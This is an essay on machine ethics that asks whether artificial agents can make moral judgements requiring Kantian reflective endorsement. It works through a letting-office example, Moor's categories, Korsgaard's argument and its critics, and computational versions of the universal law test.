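# Whether artificial agents can make moral judgements that require self-reflective reasoning

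## What a moral judgement is and what the dispute is about

Machine ethics is the branch of philosophy that asks how artificial systems ought to behave and whether they can have moral capacities of their own. One of its disputes is about whether artificial agents can make moral judgements, which are judgements that something is right, wrong, good or bad. An artificial agent is a computer system that selects actions in pursuit of goals, such as a language model that can send e-mails or search files. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) hold that to judge morally an agent must step back from its own motives and principles, test them, and endorse or reject them. Critics of machine morality add that no artificial agent can do this. Others answer that most people don't do it most of the time either, and that it is unfair to hold machines to a standard people fail to meet.

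The dispute has become less hypothetical as companies give such systems work in places like hospitals and banks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, observes that the systems' morality becomes a major topic of interest in such settings. The dispute has not become much clearer, partly because writers use "moral judgement" for at least four different things and easily slip from arguing about one to arguing about another.

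### Four things that go by one name

A hypothetical example helps to keep them apart. An assistant, either a person or an artificial agent, works in a letting office. A tenant's contract on file entitles her to get her deposit back, but the manager tells the assistant to write to her that the deposit is forfeit.

Suppose the letter goes out. The tenant loses money that belongs to her, which is morally significant whatever did or did not go on inside the assistant. A mail-merge program that sent the same letter would have done her the same harm. Plenty of software has outputs with moral consequences. *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks's essay on how to build machines that are both generally intelligent and good, gives risk scores, medical diagnoses and driving as examples. Sparks notes that people in machine ethics often call these outputs "moral judgments", but asking whether a machine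 can make them amounts to asking whether it can be trusted to do the task well.

Behaviour can conform to a moral rule without involving a moral judgement. Say the office runs a program that blocks any letter whose figures conflict with the contract. A decent person would want the letter blocked too, but the program has only compared two entries in a database. Conformity can be far more sophisticated. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that developers could align AI systems within a Kantian framework even though the systems are not moral agents. So one can want a machine's behaviour to satisfy Kant's rules and still deny that the machine judges anything.

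A judgement about the letter has moral content if it is a judgement that the letter would be *wrong*, where "wrong" means more than "in conflict with the contract" or "against office policy". On Sparks's view, someone who treated every moral question as a question about maximising utility, and never saw that "right" means something more than that, would fail to make a moral judgement, however well they behaved. They would have to be able to wonder whether maximising utility was the right thing to do. He ties this to what he calls reflective distance, the ability to treat one's own motive as something one may or may not act on. This last step is a disputed philosophical claim, since holding one's own motives at a distance seems, at least at first sight, to require more than judging that the letter is wrong.

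Responsible moral agency is the ability to act for moral reasons and to answer for what one does. If a human assistant sends the letter, the tenant can blame him as well as his manager, but if an artificial one sends it, she will more likely blame the manager or the developer. Philosophers disagree about what makes an action the agent's own in the way that blame requires. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* lists three accounts: the action comes from the agent's intentions and other mental states, from a process that responds to reasons, or from the agent's normative commitments. It also warns that all three are hard to apply to AI systems, whose internal mental states (if any) cannot currently be identified.

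An agent may be able to make moral judgements without being fully responsible for its actions. A seven-year-old can judge that a punishment was unfair, but few people would hold the child fully responsible for much. Showing that machines cannot be blamed therefore does not show that they cannot make moral judgements.

### Where machines have usually stood

In 2006, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a scale of four kinds of ethical agent, which researchers still use to describe how far a machine has progressed. He restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

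Moor's lowest category is *ethical impact agents*, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually about safety or security. Examples are an alarm that warns pilots when the ground is near and a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. *Full ethical agents* make ethical judgements too, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (having states that are about something, as a belief can be about the weather). Moor's example of a full agent is a normal adult human being.

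Moor placed existing machines on the two lower levels. He considered an explicit ethical robot still "futuristic" and illustrated one with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose three built-in laws forbid them, among other things, to injure a human being. He thought machines were unlikely to reach full agency in the foreseeable future, if ever. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of systems that researchers had built or designed, likewise reported that only humans counted as full ethical agents, and criticised Moor for never defining a moral agent. Other critics dispute even the lower levels. Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, doubts that a watch should count as an agent, since the moral quality of its effects depends on how people use it. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all.

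The lower half of the scale matches the first two items in the letting office fairly well, namely outputs with moral consequences and conformity by design. The explicit agent is harder to place. Moor says that such an agent acts *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. Misselhorn compares this with Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely conforming to it, as a prudent merchant does when self-interest happens to coincide with duty. But she adds that artificial agents cannot strictly be moral agents in Kant's sense, because they have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. She places explicit agents somewhere between the merchant and the Kantian moral subject.

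Moor's wording is ambiguous on the same point. In 2007 he wrote that an explicit ethical agent will "have, or at least act as if it had", general principles of conduct, though he dropped the hedge in the 2009 version. The hedge is harmless for someone who wants to build a useful robot, but it matters a great deal for the question of moral judgement, because a system that acts as if it had a principle may only be conforming to it. Asimov's robots do have principles and consult them before acting. But as Moor describes them, they do not ask whether the three laws are right, so by Sparks's test they would not be judging.

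### What a language model does when it answers

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first adjust the numbers until the network predicts a huge body of mostly human writing well. They then adjust them further to make answers that people or automatic checks score highly more likely. Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, also token by token. This reasoning can change the answer because it becomes part of the text the network takes in, but it is not a record of the computation. It may leave out something that led to the answer, and sometimes the answer would have been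 the same without it.

So an artificial assistant in the letting office might well write a good paragraph, if asked, about why the letter would be wrong. Moor proposed evaluating robots by asking them to justify their decisions, and thought that justifications as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would establish a robot's competence in that area. Language models may already do well on this test. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that in recent research laypeople often liked moral reasoning from an AI better than moral reasoning from a person, even when the comparison was with the *New York Times*'s ethics column.

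May and his co-authors, some at Google DeepMind, separate moral *performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May thinks current systems lack competence but future ones might have it. The worry behind the distinction is called the facsimile problem. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains, a language model's architecture does not guarantee that the process behind a moral output resembles the reasoning the output appears to reflect. Asking the model about its own reasoning does not solve this problem. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman and Coleman (2025) put questions about moral processing to eight prominent models and caution that such systems can give detailed, coherent accounts of their own apparent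 reasoning, and may also give socially desirable ones.

The usual tests do not help much either. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that existing evaluations rely on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, and assess the verdict more than the reasoning. Such a test would present the contract and the letter together and ask whether sending the letter was acceptable, whereas the assistant in the office has to notice for itself that sending the letter raises a moral question.

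Competence in May's sense is still less than Kantians want, because a system could respond to all the right considerations (the contract, the tenant's interests, the deception) without ever examining its motives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a much stronger sense, which reserves "moral competence" for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and says that current language models lack competence of this kind. That is fair, but this definition makes responsible agency part of competence, so it cannot settle the narrower question of whether a model makes moral judgements.

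### Refusing the instruction and judging it wrong

Suppose the artificial assistant refuses to write the manager's letter. A filter may have matched the word "forfeit", or training may have made the assistant likely to refuse requests that resemble fraud. Developers do aim for refusals of roughly this kind. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the AI company Anthropic's public texts, notes that the discretion prescribed for the company's model Claude can include open disagreement and the refusal of harmful requests. The reasons for a human assistant's refusal are not obvious either, since she may fear a lawsuit or dislike the manager. The tenant gets the same protection in every case, but the refusal alone does not show whether the assistant, human or artificial, made a moral judgement.

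Someone who judges the instruction wrong reaches a verdict with moral content, normally for a reason, such as that the letter would deceive the tenant and cost her money that is hers. Changing the case can partly separate this judgement from mere refusal. If a contract on file showed that the deposit really was forfeit, the filter would still block the letter, but an assistant that had objected to the deception would no longer have that objection. Judgement can also occur without refusal, since a clerk who needs the job may think the letter wrong and write it anyway.

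The Kantian also requires the assistant to examine its own motive. The assistant presumably has some motive for writing the letter. The clerk may want to please his manager, and the machine's nearest equivalent is whatever disposition to follow instructions its training has left it with. On the Kantian view, judging the instruction wrong includes noticing that motive, asking whether it is a good enough reason to send a false letter, and rejecting it. Accepting a motive or principle as a reason to act, after examining it in this way, is called reflective endorsement. A clerk who rejects his motive has examined it in the same way but has not endorsed it.

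### The argument against machines, and the parity argument

With these terms in place, the case against machine judgement fits into three lines:

1. Moral judgement requires self-reflective endorsement.
2. Artificial agents cannot reflect in this way.
3. So artificial agents cannot make moral judgements.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them.

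The best-known modern source for premise 1 is Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant. *Reflective deliberation*, a set of teaching notes from Stanford University, summarises her starting point as the claim that human nature is "essentially reflective", in that people can reflect on a desire and decide whether it gives them a reason, and their inclinations never force them to act. Even if this is true, it does not establish premise 1, because people could be able to reflect on their desires without doing so in every moral judgement they make.

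Premise 2 can be read weakly, as a claim about the artificial agents that exist now, or strongly, as a claim about any that anyone could ever build. Sparks, who is close to accepting premise 1, would grant only the weak reading. He doubts that a system with a fixed reward function has reflective distance, but he sees no reason to think that machines capable of moral judgement are impossible. On the weak reading, the conclusion also applies only to the agents that exist now.

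The parity argument is an objection to premise 1 based on how people judge. An ordinary person told about the letter to the tenant will probably say "that's wrong" at once, without examining their own motives. Practically everyone would call that a moral judgement, but if premise 1 is true, it isn't one, and neither are many of the verdicts people reach in an ordinary week. A defender of the premise can accept this and say that people make moral judgements much less often than they suppose. Or the defender can drop the requirement for people, but must then explain what disqualifies the machine other than a lack of reflection. Moor made a milder version of the point when he wrote that robots don't need to be perfect to be ethically competent, "any more than we do", though he was talking about the quality of decisions, not reflection.

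The argument assumes that people seldom reflect in the required way, which is an empirical claim. It also assumes that premise 1 demands reflection on each occasion, and a defender who asks only for the ability to reflect will reject that reading. Even if the argument refutes premise 1, that alone does not show that a machine can make moral judgements. If a person's quick "that's wrong" counts as a moral judgement, it counts because of something about the person, perhaps a feeling or a sensitivity to reasons. Theories of moral judgement disagree about what that is, and an artificial assistant that produces the same words may or may not have it.

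## The Kantian case that moral judgement requires reflective endorsement

Kant argues in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the moral worth of an action depends on why the person acts. The prudent merchant does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it. Similarly, a kind man who helps people because he enjoys it deserves praise, but his help has no moral worth. If his own troubles ended his sympathy and he still helped because he ought to, his action would have moral worth for the first time.

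The letting office example makes Kant's point easier to see, though it sounds harsh. Suppose the clerk refuses to write the false letter because he likes the tenant. He does the right thing, but he might write the same letter to a rude tenant. A clerk who refuses because the letter would deceive her would refuse in both cases. Kant doubted that anyone could be certain of ever having acted purely from duty, but the motive itself is ordinary. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, describes a philosophy student whose department requires a course in logic. The student may see the point of studying logic, and she may fear losing her degree, but the natural motive is that the course is required, and acting on it is not servile.

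### Maxims and the universal law test

A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, specifying what they do, in which circumstances, and for what end. Kant tests maxims with the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on a maxim that they could also will to become a universal law.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and can borrow it only by promising to repay it, which he knows he cannot do. His maxim is roughly "when I am short of money, I will borrow it on a promise that I know I won't keep". He then imagines everyone acting on this maxim, as if by a law of nature. In that world nobody would believe such promises or lend money on them, so he could not get money as he plans. He cannot will both his maxim and a world in which everyone acts on it, because his plan depends on other people keeping the kind of promise he means to break.

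The manager's letter works in nearly the same way. His maxim is "when I would profit from keeping a deposit, I will tell the tenant that it is forfeit, whatever the contract says, so that she won't claim it". If every letting office did this, tenants would learn to ignore such letters and read their contracts. The clerk gains nothing from the deposit, so his maxim is instead "I will write whatever my manager tells me to, true or false, to keep his favour". If every clerk did this, tenants would not trust letters from letting offices and managers would have little use for them, so this maxim fails too, though less neatly.

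The parallel isn't exact. Some tenants might give up even if they didn't believe the letter, because a claim would be more trouble than the deposit is worth, so the practice could survive even if everyone adopted it. Another of Kant's formulas applies to the letter more directly. It forbids treating humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, merely as a means. The tenant cannot agree to the deception, because it would not deceive her if she knew about it.

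Some maxims fail the first test in another way. The teaching notes from Stanford University give the example of never helping others. A person who acts on this maxim can imagine a world in which nobody helps anyone, but doesn't want that world, because they would want help themselves. In *Willing the Law*, Velleman (2009) calls the two kinds of failure contradictions in conception and contradictions in the will. On his reading of Kant, the force people feel in morality is their unwillingness to live with such conflicts.

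Because the test applies to maxims, the same act can pass under one maxim and fail under another. If the tenant's contract did make her forfeit the deposit, the clerk would be telling her what it says, and everyone could do that. In an example Korsgaard takes from Plato, a man may refuse to return someone's weapon because he wants to keep it, or because the owner has gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second maxim is good, though the act is the same.

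A familiar worry is that people can rig the test by describing their maxim narrowly. If the manager's maxim were "deceive third-floor tenants on wet Tuesdays", everyone could adopt it without much damage to trust. The usual Kantian answer is that the test applies to the maxim the person is actually acting on, and the weather is not part of the manager's reason for sending the letter. I think this is right, but it makes the test depend on people knowing their own motives, which is a lot to ask.

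### Autonomy

According to Kant, a maxim that passes the test gets its authority from the agent's own reason, not from the state, God or the agent's employer. He calls this condition autonomy. The Stanford notes compare gravity with a speed limit. A stone falls without acknowledging any law, but a speed limit governs what a driver does only because she acknowledges its authority. An engineer who calls a vacuum cleaner autonomous means only that it works without supervision.

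The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, in which something other than the agent's own reason, such as desire or command, governs the agent. A clerk who refuses to write the letter only because the office handbook forbids false statements is heteronomous. He would be autonomous if he saw for himself why the letter was wrong and held himself to that reasoning, even if the handbook contained the same principle.

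### Korsgaard's argument from reflection to humanity

Korsgaard gave *The Sources of Normativity* as three lectures in Cambridge in 1992 and expanded them into a book in 1996. She asks what justifies the claims that morality makes on people. Explaining why people have moral practices would not be enough to answer this. For example, Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist, suggested that politicians invented virtue to control people. Korsgaard thinks this could be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices arose, but that nobody who believed it would give up what they most wanted for the sake of virtue.

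Her answer starts from people's ability to reflect on their own perceptions and desires. She means the structure that makes thoughtfulness possible, which she thinks other animals lack. Only some people who have it are thoughtful, and it does not guarantee that they see their perceptions and desires clearly, since she thinks knowledge of one's own mind is no more certain than other knowledge.

Noticing a desire lets a person step back from it. Suppose a clerk is inclined to write a letter because he wants to please his manager. Until he notices this desire, it simply moves him to act. Once he notices it, he can ask whether it is a reason to write the letter. If he still acts on it, he has accepted it as a reason.

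Korsgaard argues that a reflecting mind cannot act on a bare desire and needs a reason. Without one, she writes, it cannot commit itself, "at least as long as it reflects". This qualification matters for the dispute about machines because someone who never stops to think doesn't face the need for a reason.

Moral realists say that there are facts about what is worth doing and that reflection helps people find them. Korsgaard objects that people can still ask why such a fact should govern their conduct. She holds that to call something a reason, or to call it good or right, is to say that it has survived reflection. A realist will reject this premise, and with it most of the argument that follows. If reasons exist independently of reflection, reflecting on the letter may show the clerk why he shouldn't write it, but it doesn't create the reason.

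The premise also leads to a regress. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has left his money to medical research. Among his papers she finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and she is tempted to suppress it. She would disapprove of herself for doing so, but she has read David Hume and thinks people disapprove of injustice because it usually does harm. This injustice would do none, so she sets her disapproval aside and thinks of the good the money could do. But she can also ask whether her inclination to care about usefulness is a reason, just as she asked about her disapproval, and so on without end.

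The lawyer can approve of morality in general and still not know whether to act on this particular motive. Korsgaard therefore sides with Kant, who holds that moral agents test each motive as it comes up. Hume used reflective endorsement to justify morality, but Korsgaard writes that on the Kantian view the test is "morality itself".

Kant stops the regress by arguing that a free will must act on some law and must give itself that law, which is what the categorical imperative requires. Korsgaard accepts this argument but thinks it proves less than Kant supposed, because it leaves open whom the law covers. Someone could make it a law to act on whatever desire they have at the moment, or to serve their own interests over a lifetime. Morality requires a law that all rational beings could act on together in a workable system of cooperation.

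The law someone adopts depends on what Korsgaard calls their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their life worth living. People usually have several, such as friend, member of a religion or psychiatrist. Obligations come from what an identity rules out, as when someone says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that". The clerk may think of himself as a loyal employee or as an honest man, and he will weigh the manager's instruction differently depending on which.

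People can give up most of these identities, but Korsgaard argues that they need at least one. A person with no practical identity would have no reasons, and a reflective being cannot act without reasons. The need for an identity therefore comes from being human, which here means being an animal that needs reasons. Anyone who treats an identity as a source of reasons is relying on their humanity, and Korsgaard concludes that they must value it. If they ask why humanity matters, they are asking for a reason, and so are still relying on their humanity. The regress stops there because they cannot give up their humanity and keep asking.

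The argument is clever, but the step from relying on humanity to valuing it is doubtful. Hunger makes a sandwich worth having, but it doesn't follow that hunger is worth having. Korsgaard replies that someone who refused to value humanity would have no reasons at all, but a sceptic may accept that. In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea also objects that Korsgaard cannot justify the critical resources people use to choose among their identities, so giving oneself a law becomes arbitrary.

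Even if the clerk must value his own humanity, he may not have to value the tenant's. Korsgaard admits that consistency doesn't require him to, since he could grant that the tenant's humanity matters to her as his does to him. Korsgaard's answer is that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. If the tenant asks "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", he cannot hear the question as mere noise. He would resent such treatment and think that the other person had an obligation to stop. If he sees himself as one person among others, he has to admit that he has the same obligation. Korsgaard considers an egoist's objection that this only shows how easily people give in to one another. Her reply depends on the claim that the egoist cannot listen to the tenant without already treating her as someone whose reasons count.

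### Cohen's Mafioso

*The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the book version of Korsgaard's lectures, includes a response by G. A. Cohen in which he describes a Mafioso living by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso sees nothing wrong with breaking a promise to an outsider or leaving a stranger to suffer. But when the code requires something hideous and he would rather run away, he steels himself and does it, because he could not live with himself otherwise. He has tested his impulse to run away against his practical identity, so by Korsgaard's account he seems to have an obligation to do something terrible.

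In her reply, Korsgaard concedes that the obligation is in some sense real. This fits her lectures, where she says that a more fundamental identity neither cancels the laws of narrower ones nor always overrides them. But she thinks the Mafioso stopped reflecting too soon. He ought to go on until no further question arises, and if he did, he would reach the value of humanity and see that he had to give up his way of life.

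Other Kantians want to concede less. Mitchell-Yellin's *Deep Reflection* (2016) defends Korsgaard as an orthodox Kantian for whom moral obligations are inescapable and overriding, and attributes the Mafioso's immorality to inadequate reflection. Carla Bagnoli's *The Mafioso Case* (2009) adds that proper reflection requires relating to others as having equal standing, which immoralists cannot do. On her account, reason can show the Mafioso a change that it would make sense for him to undertake, but she does not claim that it can force him to be moral on pain of incoherence.

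These replies are only as good as their standard of adequate reflection. If "adequate" just means "leading to morality", they are circular. Korsgaard's rule of reflecting until no question remains avoids this problem, but it leads the Mafioso to morality only if her argument about humanity works.

Cohen also doubts that wrongdoing must threaten one's identity. According to the blogger Matthew Wang Downing, Cohen points out that people may do what they themselves consider wrong and find it typical of them. Korsgaard allows for some of this. In a passage from the book quoted in the Stanford notes, she says that people can stop being themselves "for a bit" and still return to who they were.

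The Mafioso matters to the question of moral judgement even if Korsgaard's reply succeeds. He steps back from his wish to run away and rejects it by a standard he accepts, which is more reflection than many decent people do before acting. If reflective endorsement makes something a judgement, then he makes a judgement, even though it is badly wrong.

### Enoch's shmagent

Korsgaard's argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that the norms of reason and morality follow from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch objected in 2006 that someone might not care about being an agent. He imagines a speaker who agrees with Korsgaard about the aim of action but says, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent" (quoted in Ferrero, 2009, *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*). A shmagent is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever the theory says all agents must have.

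Enoch compares agency to a game. The rules of chess specify how a knight moves, but they don't give anyone a reason to play. If agency is like chess, its rules bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason must come from outside the rules.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency has a wider scope, since playing chess or practising law is a way of acting, and so is deciding to give up either. Second, people cannot leave agency in order to assess it. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worthwhile, but someone who considers whether agency is worthwhile is still looking for reasons and so exercising agency. Ferrero admits that people can lose their agency by falling asleep, and can even end it deliberately by suicide, but someone deliberating about suicide is still weighing reasons. A shmagent who argues with a philosopher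 is therefore exercising the agency he claims not to care about.

A language model can produce the shmagent's speech on request, but this does not establish that the model is genuinely taking part in the exchange of reasons. Ferrero's reply would apply to the model only if it were taking part.

The reply works up to a point against a human shmagent. It shows that nobody can argue from outside agency, but a prisoner who cannot leave may still ask why he should respect the prison's rules. Later defenders of constitutivism have tried to rely less on inescapability. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have mistaken the source of agency's authority and overestimated Enoch's objection. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, agents can have reasons because of what agency is even if they have no reason to be agents. That seems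 plausible, since a parent can have duties to a child without having had a reason to become a parent. None of this shows how much morality one can derive from the concept of an agent, a question Ferrero expressly leaves aside.

### From what binds people to what counts as judging

If Korsgaard is right, she has explained why moral reasons have authority over beings who can reflect. It does not follow that an agent must reflect in order to judge that something is wrong, and the case against machines needs this further claim. Similarly, a contract may bind the parties because they consented to it, but an outsider can judge that it is binding without consenting to anything.

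The gap is most obvious when people judge someone else's conduct. A friend of the tenant reads the letter and says it was wrong to send it. She never had a motive for sending it, so she has no impulse to step back from. She may have tested the manager's maxim, or just seen that he was lying. A Kantian could restrict the requirement to judgements about what to do oneself, but then the case against machines would no longer cover judgements like the friend's.

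Korsgaard's claim that "right" means "has survived reflection" offers one possible defence, since it may seem to imply that nobody can judge an act right without reflecting. But an engineer can judge that a bridge would survive a flood without flooding it. An experienced clerk can likewise judge that his motive for writing the letter would not survive reflection, without going through the reflection. He does need some grasp of what reflection is, and perhaps the ability to reflect.

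A better defence is that reflection makes a judgement a person's own. Someone who says "that's wrong" only because their church or manager taught them to say it seems to be passing on someone else's verdict. If they examined the principle behind it and accepted it, the verdict would become theirs. This defence has some merit, but it supports the requirement only if reflection is the only way to make a judgement one's own. People have many beliefs about their friends that they have never examined, and nobody thinks those beliefs belong to someone else.

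Kant does not seem to have required explicit reflection for every moral judgement. In the *Groundwork* he says that ordinary people do not think of the moral principle in its abstract form but always have it before their eyes and use it in judging. Ferrero, who defends Korsgaard's general strategy, writes that agency "is not necessarily self-reflective". Anyone who makes reflective endorsement a condition of judging at all therefore goes further than either Kant or Ferrero, and has to specify the condition precisely.

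### The five conditions

Reflective endorsement has at least five parts. The breakdown is this reference's own, and neither Kant nor Korsgaard sets it out like this.

1. *Representing one's own motive.* The clerk notices that he is inclined to write the letter because he wants to please his manager.
2. *Questioning it.* He treats this wish as something he may or may not act on.
3. *Assessing it by a standard.* He asks, for instance, whether everyone could act on his maxim, or whether an honest man would.
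4. *Accepting or rejecting it.* He concludes that pleasing the manager is not a good enough reason to deceive the tenant.
5. *Acting on the verdict.* He refuses to write the letter, and does so because of what he concluded.

A person can do all this in a second or two, and the parts needn't be separate conscious steps. Given Korsgaard's view of self-knowledge, the first part does not require certainty. But if the clerk's real motive is fear of losing his job and he examines only his wish to please, he has endorsed or rejected the wrong motive.

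The third condition is difficult because it requires deciding which standards qualify. If only Kant's does, neither the Mafioso nor anyone else with a seriously mistaken morality makes moral judgements. That would be strange, since people who condemn his code usually think he makes moral judgements but gets them wrong. If any standard qualifies, a clerk who checks his motive against office policy meets the condition without considering whether anything is wrong. A reasonable middle position is that the agent must take the standard to settle what they ought to do and also be able to question it. The Mafioso meets this if he can wonder whether his code is right, even if he always decides that it is.

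Taken strictly, the fifth condition is too strong, since it implies that the clerk who thinks the letter wrong but writes it because he needs the job hasn't made a moral judgement. Korsgaard can count him as making one because she distinguishes between power and authority, following the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. Reflection doesn't always have the power to move people, but they concede its authority when they punish themselves with guilt and regret for ignoring it. So the condition should be that the verdict normally guides what the agent does, and that the agent regards acting against it as a failure.

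### Second-order desires and self-monitoring

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, proposed in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures in having a certain kind of desire about their own desires. Someone who wants a cigarette may also want not to want it, which is a second-order desire. If they want their desire to give up smoking to be the one that moves them to act, they have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He calls a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton". It may have conflicting desires, but it doesn't care which of them it acts on.

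Korsgaard acknowledges that her view resembles Frankfurt's. She argues that no reflective person could be a true wanton, because even someone who acts on every passing desire must treat the desire of the moment as a reason, and their commitment to that principle counts as a second-order volition.

But a second-order desire need not come from any assessment of reasons. The clerk may wish that he cared less about his manager's approval because caring keeps him awake at night. He represents his motive and wants to be rid of it, but he has not asked whether his manager's approval is a good enough reason to deceive a tenant. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should represent the person's own position any more than other desires do. Reflective endorsement is meant to answer that question because it ends in a verdict about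 whether the motive is a reason, and the agent can be asked to defend that verdict.

Self-monitoring is further from the reflective endorsement the Kantian requires. A laptop measures its own battery charge, compares it with a threshold and dims the screen when the charge is low. In a loose sense, it represents its own state, assesses it by a standard and acts on the result. But it does not consider whether low charge is a good reason to dim the screen, and it cannot question the threshold. The letting office's program likewise cannot question its rule for blocking letters that conflict with the contract, and better sensors or more detailed logs would not change this.

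J. David Velleman's *Self to Self* describes a different limit to self-monitoring. A cat that hisses at someone is aware of hissing and may be doing it to scare them away. On Velleman's account, though, the cat has no idea of itself as one of the creatures in the world, so it cannot think that they are scared of *this hissing creature*. If it sees its own tail moving, it may be puzzled until it connects the movement with what it feels itself doing. A person can go on to ask "Why am I doing this?" because a person can think of their own behaviour as that of someone in particular.

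This makes the first condition more demanding than it looks, because an agent needs some conception of itself to represent a motive as its own. Velleman thinks that people want to understand what they are doing and tend to do what makes sense to them given their desires, habits and character. But understanding a motive is not yet endorsing it in the Kantian sense, since the clerk may understand why he is about to send the letter and never ask whether he should.

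## The objection that a machine cannot be the author of its principles

Kant's universal law test looks like something a computer could run. It names no particular acts, and it works by checking for contradictions, which computers are good at. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three ways of computing it. The machine could deduce what to do directly from the facts, as long as its maxim was consistent. It could use a nonmonotonic logic, which lets new information overturn a conclusion. For example, people assume a tenant should get her deposit back until they learn that she broke the windows. Or it could handle a maxim the way people handle a surprising belief, by working out which of their other beliefs would have to change if they accepted it.

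Powers thought that deriving duties in this way needed no special intuition that only humans might have. But in an earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), he conceded that a consistency test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, which hardly anyone acts on.

### What a program that runs the test does

Later writers have tried to strengthen the test. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald, 2022) discusses a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson to program machines with a version of Kant's ethics in deontic modal logic, a formal language for obligation and permission. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) builds a logic for a reading of the test that Korsgaard also favours. On this reading, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted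 on that maxim.

Olson's main example is a version of Kant's false promise, in which Karli wants travel money from Jan. The logic represents her maxim as an action paired with its purpose. A substitution rule then replaces the names with variables, which gives the universal law that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. The proof also needs three facts about the world: someone other than Karli wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

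Suppose Karli wills both her maxim, which is to get money from Jan by making a false promise, and the universal law. Under the law, somebody makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises, so a promise to Jan is not a way of getting money. But to act on her maxim, Karli has to take it to be one. She therefore wills a contradiction, which makes her maxim impermissible without anyone having to add a rule against lying.

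Taken literally, the last of the three facts is false. If a single false promise ended all belief in promises, nobody would believe any promise now. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and that the logic will need words like "few" and "most". A more serious limitation is that someone has to supply the maxim. In Olson's example, a murder may pass the test if that person describes it as destroying a collection of cells. Olson also leaves the circumstances out of maxims, to stop people rigging the test.

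Given the letting office manager's maxim and suitable background facts, such a program would classify the maxim as impermissible. It doesn't follow that the program has rejected anything. The manager is a symbol in a formula, as Karli is, and the program had no motive of its own for sending the letter. A programmer could change that to some extent by running the test on the program's own planned letters and blocking those that fail. But the program still couldn't consider whether failing the test is a reason not to send a letter. Olson criticises earlier systems because they cannot question their moral axioms, such as "do not harm", but the universal law test is itself an axiom that Olson's system cannot question.

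People can also run the test without endorsing the result. A student in an ethics exam may correctly prove that a maxim fails and still think Kant was wrong about what this means. But the student, unlike the program, can decide whether to act on the result.

### Principles that come from someone else

Powers was not much troubled by this objection. In a 2009 essay, quoted at length in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* (Chakraborty and Bhuyan, 2023), he wrote that a Kantian machine would have no need for regret and no weakness of will. He accepted that it would also lack free will, but suggested that moral reasoning might not depend on an autonomous will.

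Ryan Tonkens argued the opposite in the same year. A Kantian agent acts on principles that its own reason gives it, so a machine acting on principles from its programmers is not a Kantian agent, however good those principles are. White reports in *Autonomous Reboot*, a reply to Tonkens, that Tonkens likens such rules to an "unchallengeable inclination", something the machine cannot help acting on. Tonkens thinks machine ethicists would want this, since a free machine could act badly and they want one that never does. He adds that anyone who built a free machine would be treating it merely as a means, and would owe it rights like those of human beings. That may be a good argument against building one, but it does not show that a machine couldn't be free.

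Sanwoolu also regards machines as heteronomous, partly because they cannot escape causal determination. But Kant thought human actions were causally determined too. He wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that with enough insight into a person's mind and circumstances, one could predict their conduct as surely as an eclipse. He still thought the person was free, because a rational being can also regard itself as bound by the moral law. The causal laws governing a machine's circuits don't settle whether it could regard itself that way, which is the point in dispute.

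Chakraborty and Bhuyan also rely on the premise that a machine has no will because it has no inclinations to overcome. On their reading of Kant, moral reasoning involves a conflict between inclination and the moral law, and agents are autonomous because they can choose the law. But Kant holds that a perfectly good will, such as God's, has nothing to overcome either. He says that "ought" does not apply to it because it already wills what the law requires, but he still calls it a will. A lack of temptation might therefore show that a machine has no duties in Kant's sense, but it does not show that the machine cannot judge. A clerk who isn't tempted to send the letter can still see that sending it would be wrong.

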